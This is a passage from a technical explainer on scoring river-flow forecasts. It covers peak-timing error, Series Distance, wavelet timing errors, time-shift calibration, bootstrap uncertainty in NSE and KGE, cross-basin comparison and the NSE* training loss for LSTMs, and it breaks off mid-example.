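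The same paper reports that the system detects 87% of peak flows with a false-alarm rate of 13%. These rates count single six-hour steps, and the steps counted as peaks make up 5% of the record, although the paper defines a peak as a flow above the 99.9th percentile. So the rates mostly describe ordinary high water. If each spell of high water lasts two days (eight steps), a forecast that copies the river one step late misses the first step, gets the other seven right and adds one false step at the end. Its detection rate is 87.5% and its false-alarm rate is 12.5%, so the published rates are what one would expect from a forecast that gives no advance warning.

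They don't prove that this system is such a forecast. During a flood on the Austrian river Traisen in May 2014, its forecast for 06:00 was too low, but the one issued at 06:00 predicted the steep rise over the next six hours. It gave 435 cubic metres per second for noon, and the observed flow was 468. The forecast was therefore 7% too low, although the paper reports an error of "less than 1%", but it was still a useful warning.

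### How the peak-timing error works

The obvious remedy is to measure the delay itself. The most common version in machine-learning work on rivers comes from Gauch and colleagues, who wanted a measure suited to hourly predictions. NeuralHydrology's *metrics*, the documentation of an open-source Python library for training neural networks on river data, sets it out in steps:

1. Find every local peak in the observed flow.
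2. Discard each peak whose prominence is below the standard deviation of the observed flow. The prominence is roughly how far the flow drops on either side of a peak before it climbs to a higher one, so a small bump on the flank of a large flood has a low prominence.
3. Remove the lowest remaining peaks until all of them are at least 100 time steps apart.
4. Around each observed peak, find the simulated peak, which is the highest simulated flow within three days on either side for daily data, or within 12 hours on either side for hourly data.
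5. Average the time differences, ignoring their signs.

If $P$ observed peaks remain, and $t_{o,p}$ and $t_{s,p}$ are the times of the $p$-th observed and simulated peak, the result is

$$\text{peak-timing error}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}|t_{s,p}-t_{o,p}|$$

The 100-step rule requires peaks to be more than three months apart in daily data, which leaves at most four a year, but only about four days apart in hourly data. Daily and hourly peak-timing errors for the same model therefore describe different sets of floods.

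Gauch and colleagues report a median timing error for the US National Water Model of 0.47 days on daily data and 6.0 hours on hourly data. Their LSTMs had lower errors on both. By comparison, if the highest simulated flow fell on a random day of the seven-day window, the average error would be (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/7, or 1.7 days. The same calculation for hourly data, with a window of 12 hours on either side, gives 6.2 hours. If Gauch and colleagues used that window, the National Water Model usually had the right day but was barely better than chance at finding the hour.

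A stricter test for forecasts is to compare them with persistence, which predicts that flow will stay at its last observed value. Persistence has a peak-timing error equal to the lead time, as long as that fits inside the window used to search for peaks, so a one-day-ahead forecast with an error of a full day times peaks no better than persistence.

### Missed peaks and errors in height

A flood service also needs to know whether the model predicts a flood at all and how accurately it predicts the peak's height. NeuralHydrology has a separate measure for each.

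The missed-peak rate is the share of observed peaks that have no simulated peak nearby. It counts only peaks above the 80th percentile of flow, a low threshold that the river exceeds one day in five. For daily data, the simulated peak must come within one day of the observed one, whereas the peak-timing error allows three days. A simulated peak that comes two days late therefore counts as missed, even though the peak-timing error includes it as a two-day delay. If the 80th percentile is calculated separately for observed and simulated flow, a model that simulates half the river's flow every day will miss no peaks.

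The peak percentage error compares heights:

$$\text{MAPE}_\text{peak}=\frac{100}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left|\frac{s_p-o_p}{o_p}\right|$$

Here $o_p$ is the observed flow at peak $p$, and $s_p$ is the simulated flow at the same moment, which may not be the simulated peak. A flood simulated at the right height but on the wrong day therefore has a large height error, which partly reintroduces the double penalty.

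The high-flow volume bias measures error in the volume of high flows, regardless of when they occur. It sorts the observed and simulated flows separately from highest to lowest, sums the top 2% of each, and gives the difference as a percentage of the observed sum. Ten years of daily data have about 73 days in the top 2%. The National Water Model had a median bias of −15% on daily data.

The table shows these measures for the five-day flood from earlier sections, which peaked at 80 on day 3. Five days are too few to pick out a top 2% of flows, so the last column compares only the highest flow in each series.

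| Simulation | NSE | Peak-timing error | Peak percentage error | High-flow bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped (peak of 50, on time) | 0.71 | 0 days | 37.5% | −37.5% |
| One day late (peak of 80) | −0.94 | 1 day | 75% | 0% |
| Flat line at the mean (30) | 0 | undefined | 62.5% | −62.5% |

The late flood has the largest peak percentage error, larger even than the flat line's, although its peak is exactly as high as the river's. A reader who saw only that column would conclude that the model badly underestimates floods and might look for missing rain, when the fault is probably in how fast the model moves water downstream. The high-flow bias gives the right diagnosis here, but it can't show whether the high flows came in the right storm, or even the right year. An overestimate of one flood can also cancel an underestimate of another.

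### Weak points of the peak-timing error

Peak-timing error is designed to measure only timing, so the damped simulation has an error of zero even though it would never trigger a warning on a river that overflows at 60. The measure also has weaknesses that are harder to spot.

The search window caps the timing error for each flood at three days in daily data, even if the model simulates the flood two weeks late. The same cap applies to a flood that the model misses completely, and the error may be much smaller because any small bump near the right date counts as the simulated peak. A model that misses most floods could have about the same average error as one that reliably simulates them two days late, although the first model is useless and the second would be easy to correct.

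A flat simulation has no peak to match, so the timing error depends on how the software breaks ties. If it takes the first of several equal values, the error is three days. If the simulated flow is slowly declining after an earlier storm, the highest value is the first in the window, and the model appears to be three days early even though it did not simulate the flood.

False alarms don't affect the peak-timing error either, because the procedure starts from the observed peaks. If a model simulated an identical short flood every seventh day, whatever the weather, each seven-day window would contain exactly one of these floods. The peak-timing error would be about 1.7 days, and a reader could not tell from that figure that the model ignored the weather.

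Daily data also hide timing errors of a few hours. Suppose every short flood in a simulation comes six hours late. The peak moves to the next calendar day only if the delay carries it past midnight, which happens to about one flood in four, so the average timing error in the daily data is 0.25 days. A model that times three floods in four perfectly and brings the fourth a full day late has the same average error. The difference between these models matters a great deal to people who rely on flood warnings along small streams.

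Finally, averaging absolute timing errors hides whether the model's floods are early or late. RavenR, an R package for hydrological modelling, keeps the sign in its function *rvn_annual_peak_timing_error*, which subtracts the day of the observed yearly peak from the day of the simulated one, so negative values mean that the model is early. Its documentation warns that the simulated maximum may belong to a different event. If the model puts the year's largest flood in October and the river had it in April, the "timing error" is about six months. A signed average can also hide errors, since a model that is five hours early for half the floods and five hours late for the rest has an average error of zero. Reporting both signed and unsigned errors, along with hits, misses and false alarms, removes most of these ambiguities with little extra work.

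### Series Distance

Peak measures use one point per flood, which may not be enough. Ehret and Zehe illustrate this with an invented but realistic meeting after a flood. The head of the dike defence complains that the forecast peak was too high, so many people filled sandbags for nothing. The operator of a flood basin is happy with the timing of the rise but says the forecast flood took much too long to recede, so the basin stood partly empty needlessly.

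Their method, Series Distance, imitates what a hydrologist does when looking at two hydrographs side by side. Seibert, Ehret and Zehe (2016), in *Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations*, revised it, and the procedure now goes as follows:

1. Smooth out tiny wiggles in both hydrographs, which often come from the sensor.
2. Find the flood events in each, pair those that belong together, and count hits, misses and false alarms.
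3. Divide each event into rising and falling limbs. If one event has more limbs than the other, merge the small ones step by step and look for the simplification at which the two events match best.
4. Pair points at the same relative position on matching limbs, for example halfway through the rise.
5. For each pair, record the difference in time and the difference in flow separately.

When the five-day flood comes one day late, each pair of matched points is one day apart but has the same flow. The damped simulation has no timing error, but it is 5 too high at low flow and 30 too low at the peak. A person looking at the charts would describe the errors this way, but MSE and KGE don't give this information. Reporting the rising and falling limbs separately also helps diagnose errors, because the rise depends largely on the rain, while the recession depends more on the basin.

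Deciding what counts as an event is difficult. The first version of the method used a fixed flow threshold and often produced odd misses and false alarms when one hydrograph peaked just above the threshold and the other just below. Seibert and colleagues therefore let users supply their own list of events or treat the entire record as one long event. They found that using one long event works well, but it doesn't provide the counts of misses and false alarms, which flood services need most.

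Separating errors in timing from errors in height does not always improve a forecast. Seibert and colleagues used six years of data from a small alpine basin to draw two sets of uncertainty ranges around a simulation, one from ordinary errors in flow and the other from combined errors in time and flow. The ranges from ordinary errors were narrower and statistically better. Allowing for shifts in time widens the range everywhere near a steep rise, and in this basin the widening outweighed the benefit.

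### Timing errors from wavelets

Wavelets can be used to assess timing errors without picking peaks. Demargne, Seo and colleagues (2011), in *A wavelet-based approach to assessing timing errors in hydrologic predictions*, argued that errors in timing and in height often have different sources, such as the routing of water along the channel and the conversion of rain into runoff, and used wavelets to isolate the timing. Towler and McCreight (2021), in *A wavelet-based approach to streamflow event identification and modeled timing error evaluation*, developed this into a complete procedure.

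A wavelet is a short burst of waves that dies away on both sides. Towler and McCreight use the Morlet wavelet,

$$\psi(\eta)=\pi^{-1/4}\,e^{6i\eta}\,e^{-\eta^2/2}$$

They stretch it to many different lengths (timescales) and slide it along the observed record. Wherever the river rises and falls in step with a wavelet of a given length, the match is strong, and its strength is called the power. Because the wavelet is a complex number, with a cosine and a sine part, the match also has a phase, which gives the position of the flow within the wave. The timing error follows in four steps:

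1. Keep only those times and timescales at which the observed power is significantly higher than that of random noise with the same persistence from one hour to the next. These are the events.
2. Average the power of the events at each timescale. The timescales where this average peaks are the river's characteristic ones.
3. Combine the observed and simulated transforms and read off the phase difference $\varphi$ at the strongest point of each event. With $T$ the timescale, the delay is

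$$\Delta t=\frac{\varphi}{2\pi}\,T$$

4. If the two series have no significant power in common at that point, count the event as a miss and leave its timing out.

Towler and McCreight tested their method by shifting a flood on Onion Creek in Texas by five hours. At the characteristic timescale of 22 hours, the method found a phase difference of 82 degrees, which corresponds to the correct five hours. It can't measure delays longer than half the timescale, because a wave more than half a cycle late looks early. At a timescale of eight hours, for example, a flood five hours late appears three hours early.

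This limit affects results on real rivers. On the Pemigewasset River in New Hampshire, the National Water Model's first flood in a three-month record was 10.7 hours late at a timescale of 24.8 hours. That result alone could equally mean the flood was 14.1 hours early. The longer timescales of 111 and 148 hours gave delays of 10 and 12 hours, well below the limit, which shows that the flood was late. The second flood was 3.6 hours early at the 24.8-hour timescale, so the average of the two errors, 3.5 hours late, is wrong for both floods.

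The method's main advantage is that it separates errors from different processes, which a single peak-timing error would combine. The Taylor River in Colorado rises and falls daily in spring as snow melts in the afternoon sun, and has longer floods after summer rain. At a timescale of 23.4 hours, the model reproduced 8 of 11 snowmelt events and was on average six hours early. At 99 and 118 hours it reproduced none of the events, so there was no timing error to correct.

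Timing can also get worse when developers update a model to improve other things. Over five years of records from Onion Creek, the median timing error at the main timescale was 1.4 hours early for the first version of the National Water Model, 2.8 hours early for the second and 3.2 hours early for the third. Each version reproduced 89% of events, and none of the updates targeted timing. On the Pemigewasset, the second version reproduced the largest share of events but had the worst timing.

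The timing average covers only the events that a model reproduces, so a version that misses the difficult floods can appear better timed. Towler and McCreight therefore report the share of hits next to each timing error. But like the peak-timing error, the procedure starts from observed events and does not count false alarms. It also needs a separate measure of peak height, because halving every simulated flow would not change the phase or the result of the noise test.

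### Shifting the water in time

Series Distance and the wavelet method are applied to a finished simulation. Lerat and Anderssen (2015), in *Calibration of hydrological models allowing for timing offsets*, aimed to account for these offsets while fitting the model. On Australia's Corang River, their model put the peak a day early in two of four floods, which produced large errors even though the shape of the flood was about right. Adjusting the parameters to reduce those errors could worsen a model that represented the river's dynamics correctly.

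They write the observed flow $f$ in terms of the simulated flow $g$ with a function $\phi$ that shifts the clock:

$$f(t)=\phi'(t)\,g(\phi(t))+\varepsilon(t)$$

The remaining error in flow is $\varepsilon$. The function $\phi$ must always increase, so that events stay in order, and it must leave the start and end times of the record unchanged. The factor $\phi'$, the rate at which shifted time advances, keeps the total volume unchanged, because passing the same volume of water in half the time doubles the flow rate.

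At one extreme, $\phi(t)=t$ means no shift, and the whole difference between the hydrographs counts as an error in flow. At the other, one can choose the shift that leaves no error in flow at all, by pairing the moments at which the same amount of water has passed the gauge in both series. If half of the observed flood had passed by day 3 and half of the simulated flood by day 4, then day 3 corresponds to day 4. (Lerat and Anderssen first rescale the simulated volume to the observed one and add a tiny constant flow, since the pairing fails when the river is dry.) Their method uses a weighted average of the two, with a weight $w$ on no shift:

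$$\phi(t)=w\,t+(1-w)\,\phi_\text{volume}(t)$$

To test this, they simulated the flow from a series of 50 artificial storms using a simple storage model with a known parameter. They then delayed each storm by a random time of up to 48 hours, changed its size by up to 25%, and fitted the parameter again using the altered rain. Across about 110,000 runs with various settings, estimates based on the ordinary squared error ($w=1$) were off by a median factor of 1.7, compared with 1.07 for $w=0.1$. Ordinary calibration did worst in basins that respond quickly, where even delays of up to eight hours caused large errors, while errors in storm size hardly mattered.

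This is good evidence that the double penalty can distort a calibration as well as a score. It is weaker evidence for the method, because the same model produced both the simulations and the "observed" flow, and the experiment introduced exactly the kind of fault that the method removes.

A low weight $w$ also means that the criterion barely penalizes a simulation that is too flat. Suppose the simulation is a flat line at the observed mean. Speeding up its clock during the flood and slowing it in dry weather squeezes the constant flow into the shape of a flood. The equations show that the remaining error at each moment is $w$ times the original, so with $w=0.1$ the squared error falls to 1% of the variance of the flow, equivalent to an NSE of 0.99. The storage model has one free parameter and can't easily produce a flat line in response to storms, but a neural network trained on the same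 criterion could.

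## How far a score can be trusted, and compared between rivers

A score comes from one stretch of record, usually a few years on one river, and another stretch would give a different score. With daily flow, the difference is often large enough to change which model looks best. The main cause is that model errors tend to grow with the flow. A model that is typically 20% off misses by 2 cubic metres per second when the river carries 10, and by 200 when it carries 1,000. The flood day then adds 10,000 times as much to the total squared error as the dry day.

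### A few days decide the score

How much of the total error falls on flood days depends on how skewed the river is. Suppose the whole record of daily flow follows a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of flow has a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the model's error is always the same percentage of the flow. The wettest fraction $p$ of days then contributes

$$\text{share of squared error}=\Phi(2\tau-z_p),\qquad \text{share of absolute error}=\Phi(\tau-z_p)$$

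Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. For the wettest 1% of days, between three and four days a year, $z_p$ is 2.33:

| $\tau$ of the record | Standard deviation ÷ mean flow | Share of squared error | Share of absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 9% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 1.31 | 37% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 2.91 | 75% | 20% |

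Error can be even more concentrated in real records. Knoben, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes*, cite a basin where 10 of about 4,000 time steps produced about 70% of a model's total error. They also cite a study of 671 US basins. In many of them, half of the error came from fewer than 20 days out of 15 years.

Suppose a model has an NSE of 0.80 on a 4,000-day record, and ten flood days carry 70% of the squared error. Those ten days account for 0.14 of the 0.20 shortfall from a perfect score of 1, and the other 3,990 days account for 0.06. Halving the error on every one of those 3,990 days would raise NSE only to 0.845. If the errors on the ten flood days were 20% larger, NSE would fall to 0.74.

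Four times as much data halves the uncertainty of an ordinary average, but the mean squared error of a river-flow forecast can need more. Suppose the chance of a flow above $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-3}$, so that floods of twice the size are eight times as rare, and that errors grow in proportion to flow. Squared errors of twice the size are then only 2.8 times as rare. A distribution with such a heavy tail has a finite mean but an infinite variance, and halving the uncertainty of its average takes about eight times as much data. Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling*, attribute the substantial uncertainty they found in both NSE and KGE to these heavy tails.

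The same few floods dominate the correlation and variability terms of KGE. Its volume term is steadier because it uses plain sums.

### Resampling the years

Clark, Vogel and colleagues measured the uncertainty on 671 US basins with little human disturbance. Clark and Shook (2025), in *Bootstrap Analyses of Sampling Uncertainty in Goodness-of-Fit Statistics*, document the software for the method, an R package called gumboot. Its main tool is the bootstrap, which creates alternative records out of the real one:

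1. Cut the record into water years, which start in October, so that a winter's snow and the flood it causes in spring stay together.
2. Draw years at random, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the old one. Some years appear twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Calculate NSE or KGE on the new record.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and report the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores.

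Here is an invented ten-year record. Nine ordinary years each have a total squared error of 10 and a total squared departure from the mean flow of 40. One flood year has 64 and 640. The model's NSE on the real record is 1 − 154/1,000, or 0.85. (For simplicity, the mean flow stays fixed when the years change.)

| Times the flood year is drawn | Chance | NSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.85 |
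| 2 | 19% | 0.87 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 0.88 or higher |

The 5th to 95th percentile interval is 0.75 to 0.88, and it depends entirely on how often one particular year appears.

The package also runs a jackknife, which leaves out one year at a time and recalculates the score. With $\theta_i$ the score without year $i$, $\bar\theta$ the average of these scores and $n$ the number of years, the standard error is

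$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2}$$

In the example, leaving out an ordinary year gives 0.85 and leaving out the flood year gives 0.75, so the jackknife standard error is 0.09. The standard deviation of the bootstrap scores is only 0.05. A gap like this suggests that a single year controls the result. The jackknife-after-bootstrap combines the two methods by taking only the bootstrap records that omit a given year and checking how much the estimated uncertainty changes. In the example, it drops to zero without the flood year.

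For most of the 671 basins, the intervals around both NSE and KGE were wider than 0.10, yet many papers treat much smaller differences in these scores as progress.

Aerts, Hoch and colleagues (2024), in *On the importance of discharge observation uncertainty when interpreting hydrological model performance*, applied the method to six conceptual models on 299 British catchments, with seven years of test data. They used the non-parametric KGE, which should depend less on single floods, but the uncertainty ranged from about 0.1 to more than 0.6 and was often larger than the differences between models.

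The bootstrap can only resample floods that the gauge recorded, so ten quiet years will produce a narrow interval even if a large flood in year eleven would greatly change the score. It can also fail on rivers that dry up. Knoben and colleagues had to drop four of their 559 basins because some years had no flow, which breaks the calculation of correlations and standard deviations.

Resampling also treats the gauge readings as correct. Most gauges measure the water level and convert it to discharge with a curve fitted to occasional direct measurements. For the British catchments, the median uncertainty of the resulting discharge was 20% at low flows, 15% at average flows and 12% at high flows. The high-flow figure excludes the highest 5% of flows, which largely determine NSE and for which Aerts and colleagues expect much larger errors.

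### Estimating the efficiency from a fitted distribution

Another approach is to replace the formula with one that varies less between samples. Lamontagne and colleagues treat the efficiency as a fixed property of the river and the model, and NSE calculated from a finite record as an estimate of it. In controlled random experiments based on 447 watersheds, NSE was generally unbiased but varied greatly between samples. NSE calculated on the logarithms of flow hardly varied but was far too high.

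A simple version of their idea shows why. Suppose observed and simulated flow are jointly lognormal with the same mean and the same spread $\tau$, and their logarithms have a correlation $\rho$. The correlation of the flows themselves is then

$$r=\frac{e^{\rho\tau^2}-1}{e^{\tau^2}-1}$$

With $\tau=1.5$ and $\rho=0.95$, $r$ is 0.88. Because the forecast has the right variability and volume, its NSE is $2r-1$, or 0.76. NSE on the logarithms of flow is $2\rho-1$, or 0.90. The logarithmic version is steady, but it estimates a different quantity, which gives floods much less weight.

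The formula may offer a way to get the steadiness without the bias. A modeller can estimate $\rho$, $\tau$ and the means from the logarithms of the flows, where no single day dominates, and then convert them into an efficiency for the real flows. Lamontagne and colleagues do this with a mixture of lognormal distributions, one for each month, because flows in April and September are rarely alike. Their estimators were considerably better than NSE and slightly better than KGE.

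The new estimate depends on the assumption that the size of errors in extreme floods can be inferred from a curve fitted mostly to ordinary days. If a model handles ordinary days well and fails once the river leaves its banks, the estimate will be steady but too optimistic. It is better suited to comparing models for water supply than to judging them for flood warning.

### Splitting the record

Hydrologists often score a model separately on wet and dry years, or on high and low flows. The NSE for the whole record need not lie between the scores for the parts. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *The divide and measure nonconformity*, show a record in which the NSE is 0.77 before a large flood and 0.75 during it, but 0.80 over both together.

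The effect can be much stronger. Take a dry spell and a wet spell of five days each:

| | Observed flow | Error each day | Squared error | Squared departures from the mean | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry spell | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Wet spell | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Both | all ten | 1 or 10 | 505 | 21,260 | 0.98 |

The squared errors simply add up. The squared departures do not, because the mean changes. The mean of all ten days is 55, which is far from every one of them, so the benchmark is much worse over the whole record than in either part. In general, if part $j$ has $n_j$ days, mean flow $\bar{o}_j$, squared error $E_j$ and squared departures $V_j$, and the whole record has mean $\bar{o}$,

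$$\text{NSE}_\text{all}=1-\frac{\sum_j E_j}{\sum_j V_j+\sum_j n_j(\bar{o}_j-\bar{o})^2}$$

The last sum is never negative. Without it, the overall NSE would be a weighted average of the parts' NSEs, and including it can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. The overall NSE therefore can't be lower than the lowest NSE among the parts, but it can be higher than the highest.

Klotz and colleagues confirmed this with altered records from Priest Brook in Massachusetts. They added noise to the observed flow and adjusted the result until it had one chosen NSE on the low flows and another on the high flows. The NSE of the whole record was often higher than both. The gap was widest when both parts scored 0.5 and the low flows made up 90% of the days. Random splits produce only a small gap, because the parts then have similar means.

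Yearly NSE can mislead even for a good learned model. Klotz and colleagues scored an ensemble of LSTMs in an arid US basin year by year. Its NSE was above 0.7 over the whole test period, but below 0 in four of the years and below −0.5 in two of those. When they replaced each year's flow variance in the NSE with the variance from the training period, most of the drop disappeared. Flow had barely varied in those years, so the yearly mean was a very good forecast and hard to beat. The yearly NSE also hid a year that the model simulated badly. That year was the worst on the fixed scale, at −0.5, but its NSE was above 0 because flow was highly variable.

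They offer the fixed-variance score as a thinking aid, not a replacement for NSE. It ranks forecasts the same way as MSE, and the MSE of a whole record is always the average of the MSEs of its parts. In the ten-day example, the fixed-variance score is 0.9995 for the dry spell, 0.95 for the wet one and 0.98 for both together. In their tests, KGE behaves much like NSE in this respect.

A common way to test whether a model will hold up in a drier climate is to train it on wet years and score it on dry ones. NSE can fall in this test even if the model's errors don't grow, because flow may vary less in dry years. A high overall NSE also doesn't show that the model is good in every season. The numbers in the ten-day example could equally come from five days on a brook and five on a larger river. Pooling the two rivers into a single NSE would then give 0.98 for a model that scores 0.50 on each,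 mostly because it predicts more flow on the larger river.

### Comparing accuracy between rivers

Scoring each river separately avoids that problem, but it doesn't address Williams's complaint in "Friends don't let friends use NSE or KGE" (2025) that both scores mix up accuracy with the variability of the flow. Williams recommends RMSE or MAE instead, but Clark and colleagues object that RMSE has the same fault.

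Both claims are easy to test on invented rivers. Suppose a model is wrong by exactly 20% of the flow every day, too high or too low at random, on three rivers. One is steady, one is flashy with the same mean flow, and one is equally flashy but ten times as large. Write $c$ for the relative error (0.2) and $v$ for the standard deviation of the flow divided by its mean, $\bar{o}$. Then

$$\text{RMSE}=c\,\bar{o}\sqrt{1+v^2},\qquad \text{NSE}=1-c^2\left(1+\frac{1}{v^2}\right)$$

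| | Steady | Flashy | Large and flashy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean flow | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation ÷ mean | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| NSE | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KGE | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| RMSE | 20.9 | 44.7 | 447 |
| MAE | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| MAE ÷ mean flow | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Williams's complaint holds, because a modeller who mapped NSE would report an excellent model on the flashy rivers and a barely satisfactory one on the steady river, though the percentage errors are identical. RMSE misleads in the opposite direction, making the flashy river look twice as bad as the steady one. MAE is the same for the first two rivers but makes the large river look ten times worse.

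Dividing MAE by the mean flow gives the same figure for all three rivers, but only because equal accuracy in this example means equal percentage error. If the model were instead wrong by 20 cubic metres per second every day on both of the smaller rivers, RMSE and MAE would be 20 on each, but NSE would be 0.56 on one and 0.99 on the other. Which score compares rivers fairly therefore depends on what counts as equal accuracy. Someone who has to keep the river below a fixed level cares about the error in cubic metres per second, while someone sharing out water by percentage cares about the relative error.

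NSE is suited to comparing rivers by how much a model improves on the mean flow. On the steady river, the mean alone is typically within 30% of the true flow, so a model that is 20% off adds little. This difference between the rivers is real, but it is not a difference in accuracy.

A score without units is an advantage in the standardised tests that Clark and colleagues want to preserve. In the table, a 5% improvement on the large river lowers its RMSE by 22, more than the whole RMSE of the steady river, so an average of RMSE over many basins would mostly reflect the largest rivers. This argument applies only to shared tests, though, and *On the Mathematical Relationship Between RMSE and NSE Across Evaluation Scenarios* points out that machine-learning papers often use entirely different datasets.

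Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues, in *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, accept both criticisms and keep KGE, but they judge each basin's score against simple alternatives. They compared the US National Water Model with 17 benchmarks at about 4,900 gauges, including the calendar-day average, rainfall scaled to the river's usual runoff, and Schaefli and Gupta's smoothed rain. The comparison showed considerable limits in the model's performance in about a third of the basins used for its calibration and about half of those where it borrows parameters from elsewhere. The basins where a benchmark outperformed the model only partly coincide with those where the model had a low KGE, so developers using a map of KGE alone would have looked in some of the wrong places.

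### Reporting scores over many basins

Gründemann and colleagues also resampled the years to get an uncertainty interval for the model's score and for each benchmark's. In each basin, they divided the overlap between the model's interval and the benchmark's by their combined span. If the model's KGE lies between 0.60 and 0.80 and the benchmark's between 0.70 and 0.85, the overlap is 0.10 and the span is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.4. In most basins, the model was clearly better or clearly worse than the benchmark despite the sampling uncertainty.

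Similar models are much harder to compare. Knoben and colleagues took 36 conceptual models, calibrated on KGE, and picked the best in each of 555 US basins by its score on a separate ten-year period. Almost every model was the best in at least one basin. They then counted any model whose KGE fell inside the best model's bootstrap interval as equally good. By this test, one model matched the best in 362 basins, even though it cannot represent snow. In 95% of the basins, at least one of the same four models was as good as the best, and in seven basins all 36 counted as equal. On Millers Creek in Texas, the basin with the most uncertain scores, irregular floods determine the scores.

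That test is too generous to the weaker model because it ignores that both models are scored on the same years. Suppose the ten-year example has a rival model whose squared error is 10% lower in every year. Its NSE is 0.86 against 0.85, well inside the interval from 0.75 to 0.88, so Knoben and colleagues would count the two as equal. A paired comparison draws the same years for both models and calculates the difference in their scores. The rival then wins in all 1,000 records, by 0.01 to 0.025, so its advantage is small but consistent on this record. Paired intervals would probably have separated some of the 36 models, although a model that wins only because of one flood would still fail the test.

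Most papers that test a model on many basins report the median score. The mean is a poor summary because NSE has no lower limit. If 99 basins score 0.80 and one scores −20, the mean is 0.59 and the median 0.80. But the model with the higher median can still score lower on most rivers. Suppose model A scores 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 on three rivers and model B scores 0.75, 0.69 and 0.89. B has the higher median, 0.75 against 0.70, but A is better on two of the three rivers. Reporting the difference in each basin, and the share of basins in which each model scores higher, removes this ambiguity.

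A median over hundreds of basins is much less uncertain than the score of any single basin, because the effects of individual floods partly average out. The gap of 0.006 between the LSTM and Xia's conceptual model on 602 British basins could therefore be real, even though intervals for single basins are often more than ten times as wide as that gap. However, neighbouring rivers share storms, so 602 basins provide fewer than 602 independent tests. A careful bootstrap would therefore draw the same years for all basins in each resample.

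The median also does not show the rivers where a model fails. In the British tests, calibrating one parameter of a detailed physical model raised its median non-parametric KGE from 0.64 to 0.74. Aerts and colleagues also plotted the full distribution of scores, which shows that roughly a fifth of the 299 catchments scored below 0.40, both for the calibrated model and for the other physical model they tested. A flood service in one of those catchments could not rely on the model, even if its median score was high.

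## Learned models trained on squared error and the Nash-Sutcliffe loss

When one network learns from hundreds of rivers, the training loss determines how much each river counts. Under plain MSE, a few wet rivers can outweigh all the others, so the network may fail on dry rivers while its average error stays low.

Hydrologists usually give regional models the flow as a depth, in millimetres of water per day, to remove the effect of basin size. Suppose the flow of a wet basin has a standard deviation of 4 mm per day and that of a dry basin 0.2. A network with an NSE of 0.5 on both has an MSE of 8 on the wet basin and 0.02 on the dry one. Raising the wet basin's NSE from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the sum of the two errors by 0.16, eight times as much as simulating the dry river perfectly would. With flow in cubic metres per second, large rivers outweigh small ones in the same way.

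### Dividing by each basin's variability

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, corrected this imbalance by scaling each squared error by the variability of flow in its own basin:

$$\text{NSE}^*=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{(s_n-o_n)^2}{(\sigma_b+\epsilon)^2}$$

Here $B$ is the number of basins, $N$ the number of days in each, and $\sigma_b$ the standard deviation of the observed flow in basin $b$ over the training period. Despite its name, NSE* is a loss, so lower is better. Without $\epsilon$, each basin would contribute $N(1 - \mathrm{NSE})$ to the sum, and minimising the loss would maximise the average NSE over the training basins.

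The constant $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and it keeps the loss from becoming very large on rivers whose flow barely varies. With $\sigma_b=0.01$, the squared errors would be multiplied by 10,000 without the constant and by 83 with it. The paper's text describes the constant as an addition to the variance, but the formula adds it to the standard deviation. The constant also reduces the weight of moderately dry basins. In the example above, the scaled errors are 0.48 for the wet basin and 0.22 for the dry one, so the dry basin counts for less than half as much as the wet one, compared with 1/400 as much under plain MSE.

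Kratzert and colleagues trained networks on 531 US basins with each loss and tested them on a different decade. The table gives averages over eight networks that started from different random weights. Some networks received only weather data, and others also received fixed attributes of each basin, such as its area and climate.

| Network | Loss | Mean NSE | Median NSE | Basins with NSE of 0 or less |
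|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attributes | MSE | 0.66 | 0.73 | 6 |
| LSTM with attributes | NSE* | 0.69 | 0.73 | 2 |
| LSTM without attributes | MSE | 0.24 | 0.60 | 44 |
| LSTM without attributes | NSE* | 0.39 | 0.59 | 28 |

The new loss barely changed the median score but improved the scores of the worst-predicted rivers. It made the most difference to networks without attributes, which can't easily distinguish dry basins from wet ones and have to fit a compromise between them. Averaging the predictions of eight networks with attributes reduced the number of failures under MSE from six basins to three, but left it at two under NSE*.

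### What the Nash-Sutcliffe loss targets

Training on MSE produces the conditional mean, but Tyralis and Papacharalampous proved that training on NSE in general does not, even though the two metrics rank models identically on a single record. MSE weights squared errors equally across all possible outcomes, whereas the Nash-Sutcliffe loss divides the squared error by the spread of the flows that actually occur, which the forecaster doesn't know before the event.

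Write $Y$ for the whole series of future flows, $\bar{Y}$ for its average, and $w(Y)$ for one over its spread. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is a weighted mean, which they call the Nash-Sutcliffe functional:

$$T=\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(Y)\,Y]}{\mathbb{E}[w(Y)]},\qquad w(Y)=\frac{1}{\sum_i (Y_i-\bar{Y})^2}$$

Suppose a forecaster has to predict two days of flow. The river will either stay quiet, with flows of 1 and 3, or flood, with flows of 2 and 22, and both outcomes are equally likely. The quiet series lies 1 above and 1 below its average of 2, so its spread is 2 and its weight is 1/2. The flood series lies 10 above and below its average of 12, so its spread is 200 and its weight is 1/200. The quiet outcome therefore gets 99% of the total weight:

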